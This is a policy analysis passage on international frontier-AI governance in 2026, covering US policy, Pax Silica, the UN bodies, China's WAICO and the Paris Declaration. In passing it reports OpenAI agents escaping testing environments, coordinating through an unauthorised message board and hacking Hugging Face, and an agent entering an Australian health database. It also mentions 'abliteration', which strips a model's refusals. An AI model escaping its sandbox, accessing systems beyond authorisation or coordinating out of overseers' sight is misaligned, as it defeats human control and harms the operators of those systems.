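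Some officials had wanted more, and before the May draft they publicly compared the coming framework to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Both versions of the order explicitly rule out such an approval requirement. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. The White House then kept the result private, so a foreign government cannot copy its terms or the definition of a covered model, which is classified.

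CAISI's work is closer to what the companies propose. It tests models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Bean says one aim of the Action Plan is for the US government to lead in evaluating such risks. But CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary deals between an American agency and the leading US developers. Suppose CAISI found that an unreleased model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen. It could tell the developer, which might fix the problem for customers everywhere. But the agreements would not entitle Japan or Brazil to hear about it, and a government would be inclined to keep such a result secret.

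### Pax Silica

The administration leads a large group of governments on AI through Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains AI depends on, from minerals to data centres. The seven founding signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline by the technology think tank ITIF. By the second summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, the members also included Argentina, Costa Rica, the European Union, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Norway, the Philippines, Qatar, Sweden and the United Arab Emirates, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

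ITIF counts 25 signatories by August, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. The two counts would match if Taiwan takes part without having signed.

The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, mentions "frontier foundation models" only in a list of technologies on which members might work together, alongside semiconductors, energy and mineral refining. Members say they will reduce excessive dependencies, screen investments more carefully and cooperate in enforcing their rules on sensitive technology. They will also "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. Pax Silica offers this access to countries that are reliable members of a supply chain, whereas Altman's forum would offer it to countries and companies that follow its safety rules.

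At the June summit, the United States added a separate statement on AI opportunity. Presenting it, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs the initiative, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Eight days earlier, Altman had pitched his forum in Évian with Trump present.

Landau said at the summit that more than 20 countries supported the statement. The State Department's list, published the next day, had nearly three dozen, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). ITIF and Bean both put the number at 35.

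Signatories of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* "support" policies that advance innovation and "aim to champion" a pro-growth environment in which companies can "test, deploy, and scale" AI. This wording is milder than MLex's description of the signatories as committing to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement presents testing as something companies should be free to do, and it sets no tests of its own. A government could sign it and still pass a law requiring testing, arguing that people invest more in technology they trust.

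Joining Pax Silica has not stopped governments from asking for stricter rules. The European Commission signed the founding declaration on the EU's behalf in June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and in September it backed the leaders' call for mandatory testing of frontier models.

The third text, the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November, has far fewer signatories. The State Department lists the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). These are the seven founders plus India and two Gulf states. Neither the European Union nor any of its members signed, although the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

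The signatories agreed on two kinds of assets to protect. One is sensitive technology, including software and know-how, whose theft could give an adversary a military or economic advantage. The other is infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications. They also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience.

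| | Signatories | What it covers | Safety tests for models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | 7 at first, about 25 by August 2026 | Supply chains, investment security, access for trusted partners | None |
| AI Opportunity statement, June 2026 | 35 | Regulation that favours innovation, joint research, private investment | None |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technology and infrastructure; five proposed working groups | None |

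The working group on security and resilience is the most likely to take up model safety later, because adversaries would very much like to steal a frontier model's weights. But protecting a model from theft is a different problem from finding out how it will behave when customers use it.

Pax Silica is also a weaker arrangement than its list of members suggests. Bean reports that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and point out that Canada and Mexico are missing. Bean still considers it the best-placed grouping for its purpose, but found few tangible results by August. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had provided or the department had spent.

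None of the three texts gives China a role. The November declaration refers to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers without naming China, but Chinese state media took it as aimed at their country. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories "an exclusive small circle".

### The channel with China

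The administration has nevertheless dealt with China directly. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, US officials announced plans for a line the two governments could use to contact each other about AI incidents. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both sides confirmed in statements on 26 September that they would set up the line. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

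A channel of this kind needs a definition of an incident and an office on each side that will answer. The AP report mentions neither, and it describes the Chinese statement as "light on details". If an AI agent made by an American company broke into a Chinese port's computers without being told to, it is unclear whether the company would have to inform Washington, whether Washington would then have to inform Beijing, and how soon. Such a case is plausible. On 23 September, Australia announced that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

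The channel fits the distinction that Kratsios drew at the Security Council. Two governments can share warnings without giving anyone authority over them or agreeing on what makes a model safe. For the same reason, the channel does little for third countries. Australia, for example, would learn of an incident only if one of the two governments chose to pass on the news.

### Can the United States lead without a binding standard?

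A good test method can spread even without a federal requirement behind it. If NIST publishes a sound way to measure uplift, a regulator in Brussels or Seoul can write that method into its own rules. Foreign governments would then be requiring a method that the United States developed, which would be an odd result for an administration that dislikes foreign regulation of American companies.

Mutual recognition is harder because it requires a certificate that other countries can accept, and the American system does not produce one. CAISI's access to models depends on the developers' consent, the June order sets no pass mark, and a company can release a model without submitting it. A foreign regulator could read CAISI's published results but could not tell its public that every American frontier model had met a given requirement.

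Congress could change this, but as of 4 December 2026 none of the three major proposals its members had put forward to regulate frontier AI had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. By contrast, a bipartisan draft from June would have temporarily suspended certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

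Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions. It would also allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and there could be several new generations of models by then.

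The MONITOR Act would probably be the easiest for a foreign regulator to work with, because each approval would apply to a particular model, and another country could accept or reject it. The FRONTIER Act would give that regulator a counterpart in Washington with the power to block a model, but a model it didn't block would not have met any standard. The SAFE AI Act would give American officials the most knowledge of what happens inside the labs, but its value abroad would depend on how much they could share.

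How any such law treats foreign models also matters a great deal. A law covering every model offered in the United States would apply to Chinese developers too, as Hassabis's test would. If it covered only companies based in the United States, Chinese developers would be exempt, and the administration's worry about losing ground to China would be much harder to address.

### The administration's reasons and the critics' reply

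In New Delhi, Kratsios gave the fullest account of the administration's reasons. He believes that rules made out of fear can do great harm, and gave the example of nuclear power, which he said could have been a foundation of abundance but went unrealised for decades. This harm is easy to overlook, because nobody can name the patients whom a delayed medical system would have saved. The risk is greater with global rules, because a country that regulates badly can't learn from its neighbours' rules if they have all adopted the same one.

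He also argued that governance "must be local". A country with few doctors may reasonably accept more risk from a medical model than Switzerland would, and an international committee has no obvious right to overrule it. In his view, focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. His point about established companies is close to Aidan Gomez's complaint about the labs' plans.

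China is the other large reason. In a body with one vote per state, the United States would have no more say than a country with no AI developers, and China could win majorities without building a better model. If inspectors cannot verify what happens in Chinese labs, a global limit on AI would in practice bind only the countries that obey it and slow down those most open to inspection. As for the UN, Kratsios described international efforts as either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of self-determination. "Purely symbolic" fits the Global Dialogue reasonably well so far, since it can discuss rules but not make them.

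The argument for local rules is persuasive for schools and hospitals, but less so for the dangers that CAISI tests for, because cyberattacks and pathogens cross borders.

Critics also doubt that the administration leaves other countries as free as it claims. According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, the plan threatens to penalize allies that don't match American export restrictions, and it treats partners largely as potential customers or obstacles. If so, Washington does want other governments to change their laws, but through bilateral pressure instead of a vote. Another Atlantic Council analysis adds that the same export controls limit what the United States can offer its partners, and that governance is the country's weakest area in AI.

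Countries that dislike these terms have alternatives. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) points to Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, which anyone can download and run, and which may appeal to governments that want more control than a contract with an American supplier gives them. Kratsios's answer was that American companies can build large AI infrastructure for their partners: "They build it; it's yours." That may be true of a data centre, but it was not true of access to Anthropic's best models, which the administration cut off for foreign users four months later.

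## What do the United Nations and China's new organization offer?

The UN's two AI bodies had no power to govern anyone when Kratsios warned the Security Council in September 2026 about dialogue drifting toward global governance. One studies AI, and the other is a place for governments to discuss it. China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has a wider brief that includes technical standards. But China was still setting it up in November 2026, and has so far mostly promised training and technology for developing countries.

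The UN General Assembly created its two bodies on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, reports that the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, meaning that no country insisted on a vote. Rich and developing countries supported it for somewhat different reasons. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries at the UN), asked for fair access to AI and a full part in shaping its governance, according to Pan (2025), *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制*. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasised shared knowledge and help for countries with less expertise.

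The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of the resolution, limits both bodies to non-military AI. Their remit would therefore exclude an army's use of a frontier model but presumably include a criminal gang's use of it.

### The Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The UN secretary-general called for nominations, and the selection covered 140 countries. The members come from all five UN regional groups. Countries had reached consensus in August 2025, but they did not all agree on the members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States could not block the appointments because no country has a veto in the Assembly.

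Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, chair the panel. Its members wrote their first report in three months and released it in July 2026, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (Zhang, 2026). The report covers seven areas, from the economy and human rights to the management of AI systems. Its main argument is that policymakers need scientific evidence, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. For example, it estimates that the size of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind.

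Tanner and colleagues report that the chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. This makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to accept the same description of the problem, but it leaves a country with few experts of its own without the policy advice it needs. A minister in Ghana can learn from the report that control methods are behind, but not whether to require a test before release or what the test should be.

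The panel also publishes shorter briefs between its annual reports. One brief, published as the General Assembly's session opened in September, described how a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environments in July. The agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel can therefore report on a specific failure within about two months, but it has no right to demand a company's records and relies on what the companies and their victims disclose. A planned brief will examine how well different governance instruments work, and it may be the most useful one for people writing standards.

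### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. All 193 UN members can take part, though EJIL: Talk! reports that nearly 170 states attended, with more than 4,200 participants. Companies, researchers and civil society groups also took part. The sessions covered AI's opportunities, unequal access to AI between countries, safety, and human rights and oversight. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

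The organisers had consulted for six months beforehand and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions. Most other groups put safety first. A proposal for an international testing regime would therefore have to compete with something many governments want more, and an organization that offers training starts with an advantage.

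Governments were also divided over human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of them in the statement from the Group of 77 and China, or in Japan's or Türkiye's, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in international human rights law. According to the post, universal access to AI is the subject most likely to produce real commitments. That may be right, but commitments on access would do little to settle how to test a frontier model.

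The Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published a non-binding 18-page summary on 8 September. It records areas where they saw agreement, and protecting children is a prominent theme. The next session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an essay from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. New co-chairs are expected to work toward "common understandings" on priority areas. The essay argues that including every country gives the forum its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all of them will accept.

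The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue has no mandate beyond the New York session. That session coincides with a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which governments first committed to creating both bodies, so it would be a natural time to decide whether to continue the Dialogue.

Neither body can set binding rules, test models or inspect developers. Nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean. If researchers found that a new model gave novices substantial help with a pathogen, the panel could assess the published results, and governments could discuss them in New York the following May. But neither body could obtain the next version before its release, repeat the trial or delay the launch.

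### The Security Council meeting

The Security Council can do more because its resolutions can legally bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026 it held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control. France called the meeting as the Council's president that month, and the French foreign minister chaired it.

The Council's job is international peace and security, so France had to explain why AI models belong there. It argued that the models make expertise with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cyber, biological and chemical fields. This is a plausible argument for discussing the dangers that frontier models are tested for. It would be harder to apply to problems such as unfair hiring software, which France did not need it to cover.

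China and the United States took opposite positions at the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation. China has consistently supported a strong UN role. Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026) reports that in April a Chinese ambassador called the UN the "main channel" for global AI governance. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), the official statement of the July conference in Shanghai, endorses the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue by name.

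Supporting the UN places fairly few demands on China as long as the UN bodies cannot inspect anyone. The Shanghai statement says leading AI companies should develop models "with prudence", equip them with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. Neither the statement nor the official summary of Xi Jinping's speech at the same conference proposes that any outside body check whether they do. Xi did ask countries to oppose "overstretching" the idea of national security in AI, which reads most naturally as a complaint about American export controls.

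China and the United States are both permanent members of the UN Security Council, and either can veto a resolution. A binding rule on frontier models would therefore need both countries to support it or abstain, even though it would mainly restrict their own companies. Growing interest in AI doesn't remove this requirement. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September debate, compared with only five statements four years earlier.

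### Who has joined WAICO

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organization, WAICO, in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The agreement describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). WAICO is not part of the UN, but UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

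The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia signed (Caixin Global, 2026), as did Kenya and South Africa. Eight more countries followed at the end of July. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

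Not all of these countries are aligned solely with China. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. It makes sense for a middle-sized country to accept offers from both sides as long as neither objects.

The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November. This made China the first country to ratify. Because only three ratifications are needed, WAICO could start work soon, but possibly with very few full members.

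### How WAICO would decide and who would pay

WAICO's main organ is a Council of all member states, supported by a Secretariat. The Council must try to reach consensus before it votes. A vote requires two-thirds of the members to be present, and a decision passes if two-thirds of those present and voting support it.

If the organization had 38 members, at least 26 would have to attend, and if only 26 attended, 18 countries could decide for all 38. If it had three members, two could meet, but both would have to agree. Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for an organization of 29 and one vote for an organization of three, but those hold only if somebody present abstains. With 20 of 29 members present and all of them voting, a decision needs 14 votes.

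These rules don't give China a veto, so the other members could formally outvote it. China would still have influence because it founded the organization, hosts the headquarters and has the most technology to offer. A small member that wanted Chinese computing power or training places would hesitate to vote against China.

Members would pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which sorts countries into contribution classes, including a special one for the least developed. The Council could also take a country's level of development into account. WAICO may also accept money from other governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, which may not distort the organization's purposes.

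The provision on company money raises the same concern as in Hassabis's plan. If a Chinese cloud company donated computing power for courses in Nairobi, the students would learn on its systems and might well keep using them. If the same company paid for work on a common safety test, it would have an interest in a test that its own models pass. The agreement's safeguard covers both cases, but its strength depends on how willing the Council is to turn down a donor.

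### Does WAICO set standards?

The founding agreement lets WAICO work on standards but does not clearly give it the power to impose them. WAICO is to "align and coordinate" members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to make their systems work together. Its other functions include matching supply and demand for AI among members, building capacity, supporting open-source software and aligning its work with the UN's. Military AI is outside its scope. The agreement does not list testing models or inspecting developers among its functions.

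Accounts of WAICO emphasise different tasks among these. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards first. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* relays the more specific view of a Chinese institute, which expects common ways to classify the risks of large models, standards for algorithmic transparency, a fund for training and computing power, and joint responses to cross-border AI-enabled attacks. A shared risk classification would matter for frontier AI because a model that counted as high-risk in Brazil would also count as high-risk in Indonesia. But the institute was describing a plan, and WAICO had published no such classification.

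Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually produce legally binding principles, which might then shape negotiations at the UN. This is possible, but agreeing to "align" rules is a much weaker commitment than accepting an organization's decisions as law. A member could agree to a common specification in the Council and still decline to write it into its own legislation. The Shanghai conference statement also supports mutual recognition of standards among countries but does not establish it.

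The Chinese government's own plans are mostly about development. The foreign ministry said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries. Xi's concrete promises in July were similar, but he made them on behalf of China, not WAICO. According to the ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, develop AI application centres with six regional or political groupings, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system.

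A weather warning system can save lives, and a government may reasonably value it more than a test for biological uplift. The training offer is rather small, at 1,000 places a year, or ten per country if a hundred countries share them equally. Ten well-chosen officials could still make a difference in a ministry that has nobody working on AI.

### China's case

China's main argument is that developing countries have too little say in AI governance. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, describes them as seriously under-represented while the technology advances and the rules remain fragmented. Xi presented WAICO as a response to calls from the Global South and warned against a new "historical injustice" in AI.

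The complaint about representation is largely correct. None of the ten signatories of the American-led San Francisco Declaration is in Africa or Latin America, and Hassabis's standards body would have no seats for foreign governments. The UN consultations show that the demand for capacity-building did not originate with China.

China can also argue that its technology comes with fewer conditions. The Chinese institute contrasts downloadable models such as Qwen and DeepSeek with American ones it calls gatekept. A country that lost access to Anthropic's best models in June has reason to take this seriously, since no government can easily withdraw a model that the country already runs on its own computers. But this protection applies only to versions already published. A Chinese company could keep its next model closed, and nothing in WAICO's listed functions would stop it.

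The argument is weaker in assuming that a seat in WAICO would bring influence over frontier AI. According to the UN panel's report, the divide between countries comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, as well as from unequal access to it. WAICO would give Tanzania a vote on the organization's budget and programmes, but not on how DeepSeek trains its next model or when the company releases it, let alone on what OpenAI does.

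### The critics' case

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China's governance initiatives spread the Communist Party's political preferences and help Chinese companies sell abroad. They wrote in May, before the WAICO agreement was signed, so they were criticising China's wider diplomacy, not the agreement's text.

Their best evidence is how Chinese institutions define safety. A safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, has a content category that includes "sensitive politics", such as territorial sovereignty and historical issues. A model can do badly in such a category because it answers a question about Taiwan in a way Beijing dislikes. If WAICO adopted such a test and members required it for public purchases, American companies would have to change their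 models' answers or lose the sale, while Chinese models would already comply.

That would be a serious problem, but members would first have to agree on the test, by consensus or a two-thirds vote, and then make it a condition of purchase at home. Brazil or Kenya might see no reason to adopt China's political sensitivities. WAICO could also adopt a narrower standard with no political content, such as one for reporting security flaws.

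The argument about exports is more convincing because it depends on fewer things going right for China. One of WAICO's functions is to match supply and demand for AI among its members. China is by far the strongest AI producer among them, so much of the matching would probably connect Chinese suppliers with foreign buyers. Training courses and application centres could have the same effect if they use Chinese systems. American export packages work in much the same way, and a buyer may not mind if the product is good and the price is low.

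Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's engagement may so far have been more performance than substance. They still want the United States to take part in international bodies and shape their rules, because China gains goodwill when Washington stays away. The administration's 2025 Action Plan gave a similar reason.

### The UN bodies and WAICO compared

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue | WAICO |
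|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | All 193 UN member states; companies and other groups also take part | 38 founding states by November 2026; any state may apply |
| Powers | Publishes evidence, without policy recommendations | Discusses; the co-chairs write a summary | Takes decisions by consensus or a two-thirds vote; may align members' rules and standards |
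| Technical staff | The experts themselves, with no testing laboratory | None that tests models | A Secretariat, with no testing role in the agreement |
| States that host frontier developers | The United States voted against the appointments | The United States and China both belong | China, but not the United States |
| Duration | Three-year term | One more session, in May 2027 | No end date; members can leave with a year's notice |

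The UN includes the two most important countries, the United States and China, but can't compel either to do anything. WAICO could in principle agree on more than the UN, since its members chose to join and blocking a decision takes more than a third of the votes cast. But the United States is not a member, so a WAICO standard could affect American developers only if members made compliance a condition for selling in their markets. A developer that disliked the condition might stay out of the smaller markets.

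WAICO could add technical staff more easily than members. Its Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could set up a testing committee without amending the agreement. The committee could start with Chinese models whose weights are public, which it could run without anyone's permission. Testing a model before release would be much harder because the committee would need access from the developer, and for DeepSeek or Alibaba that would almost certainly require the Chinese government's approval.

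## What are other governments building in coalitions?

In the autumn of 2026, two groups of governments signed joint texts on frontier AI. Most of these governments host no major frontier developer. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international institution. In November some of the same leaders signed the Paris Declaration with the heads of AI companies. Neither text is a treaty, so both depend on the signatories choosing to follow them.

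The September group came together quickly and informally. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted Mark Carney to ask whether Canada would join a plan for regulating AI. Carney answered within ten minutes: "Of course. We're in." Around the same time, he was discussing it with Emmanuel Macron on a French archipelago off Newfoundland. Carney has also proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms, presumably with the Financial Stability Board in mind.

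### The September statement

Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched the statement on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it at launch. Two of the 22 were Finland's president and prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission.

Eleven of the countries were European: Norway, Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain. The other nine were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. One more country had joined by the next day, when Stanciuc listed Britain, France, Japan, India, the United States and China among the major absentees. Joining did not require countries to choose a side, since Kazakhstan, Kenya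 and South Africa had all signed the agreement to found China's WAICO two months earlier.

The leaders' first request was for companies to develop "transparent safety protocols, including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. This is weaker than "mandatory testing" suggests, because if only a company's own protocol requires a test, the company can drop the test by rewriting the protocol. The leaders may well have had laws in mind, but none promised to pass one.

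The second request was for governments and regional organisations to develop common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Kenya would probably gain more from this than Germany, which could afford to build its own testing laboratory.

The third and most ambitious request was for UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", according to the text Finland's president published. Suppose one threshold is that an AI agent can copy itself to outside computers and keep running there without help. Somebody would have to test for this, quite possibly on a model that exists only inside a lab, and the developer or its government would have to report the result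 before the institution could call a meeting.

Calling a meeting is a modest power, since the states could still disagree about what to do. But it would improve on the present arrangement. The Security Council discussed AI in September largely because France held the presidency that month. Verification would be much harder, because inspectors would need to enter labs in the United States and China, and neither country signed. The leaders set no deadline for any of the three requests.

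### The Paris Declaration

Macron hosted the next meeting on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Around 50 people took part, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, although the United States did not sign the call.

The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society organisations. The 10 November version on Government.nl adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the civil society organisations and one company, Sakana AI of Tokyo, without explanation. The other nine companies are on both lists: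 Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The wording also changed slightly. The Canadian text calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text add "verification". But the only method the signatories agreed on for verifying what a developer does is outside evaluation.

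Only five of the 20 countries that launched the September statement are on the Paris list, so the group of supporters is not fixed. Germany, Singapore and South Africa are among the 15 missing. China, Google and Meta did not sign in Paris either.

The declaration's signatories made three main commitments. They agreed to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standardized format, and to create a public repository, which might hold test protocols, benchmarks and results. The framework should focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and on loss of control, and it could draw on the existing network of national AI institutes.

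A common format would let two laboratories see whether they measured the same thing. But the most important findings, such as how much a model helps with a pathogen, are usually sensitive. A public repository would suit methods and old benchmarks better than questions for upcoming evaluations, because developers could train on anything in it.

In the second commitment, on responsibility, the signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". This is the strongest phrase in the declaration, but how much it requires depends on the country. The US government has set no mandatory federal safety standard for frontier models, so OpenAI and Anthropic have little to comply with at home. The words "or recognized" could matter more. Norway could recognise a British or American test for biological uplift instead of inventing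 its own, and then ask the companies that signed to follow it.

The developers also agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could use these qualifications to refuse almost any particular evaluator without breaking its commitment. The promise to have a means of shutting models down, including during training and internal use, is firmer and easier to check.

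The developers only acknowledged a risk from models with published weights. Their text mentions "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Nobody has a reliable way to prevent this once the weights are public, and the signatories also wanted to preserve the benefits of open models.

The third commitment is to share information and give early warning. The signatories see value in classifying incidents the same way and in promptly reporting serious cyber incidents and losses of control, and they want to hear about warning signs before harm occurs. But they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". If an agent from a signatory company broke into a hospital's computers in Finland, the declaration would give Finland good grounds to complain about a late warning, but it doesn't establish a contact for Finland to call.

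| | Firm commitments | Matters they only recognise or agree to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| Developers | Disclosure of capabilities and known risks; shutdown mechanisms; work on a governance structure with independent oversight | The risk that others strip out safeguards; the importance of constant monitoring and internal red-teaming |
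| Both | A common evaluation framework; publication of non-sensitive findings; compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise | Common incident classes; a mechanism for sharing warnings |

The declaration provides for no follow-up meeting, secretariat or deadline. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that it is unclear how anybody would enforce the commitments. These criticisms are fair, but whether a common framework has appeared by the end of 2027 should make it fairly clear whether the signatories meant the first commitment.

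### The older arrangements

The Paris signatories say they are building on earlier work, including the G7's Hiroshima process and the commitments companies made at the Seoul summit. The Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for developers in 2023. Since 2025 the OECD has run a voluntary reporting framework for the code, in which companies answer questions about how they manage risks. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft took part in the first round.

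The Seoul commitments came out of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. Letting each company set its own threshold is an obvious weakness, but the Paris Declaration has no thresholds. Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed in Seoul but are not among the Paris signatories.

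Later summits paid more attention to growth and access to AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration at the 2025 summit in Paris. Governments that still wanted to talk mainly about the dangers of AI needed another forum, which probably helps explain why the September statement began with text messages between prime ministers.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has gone furthest legally. Its framework convention on AI is a binding treaty, open to countries outside Europe. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the first day, in September 2024, but it takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The convention protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its duties fall mainly on public authorities. Governments have some choice in how they apply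 it to private companies. A country that ratified it would still need a separate law to make a developer run an uplift test.

### Withholding the market

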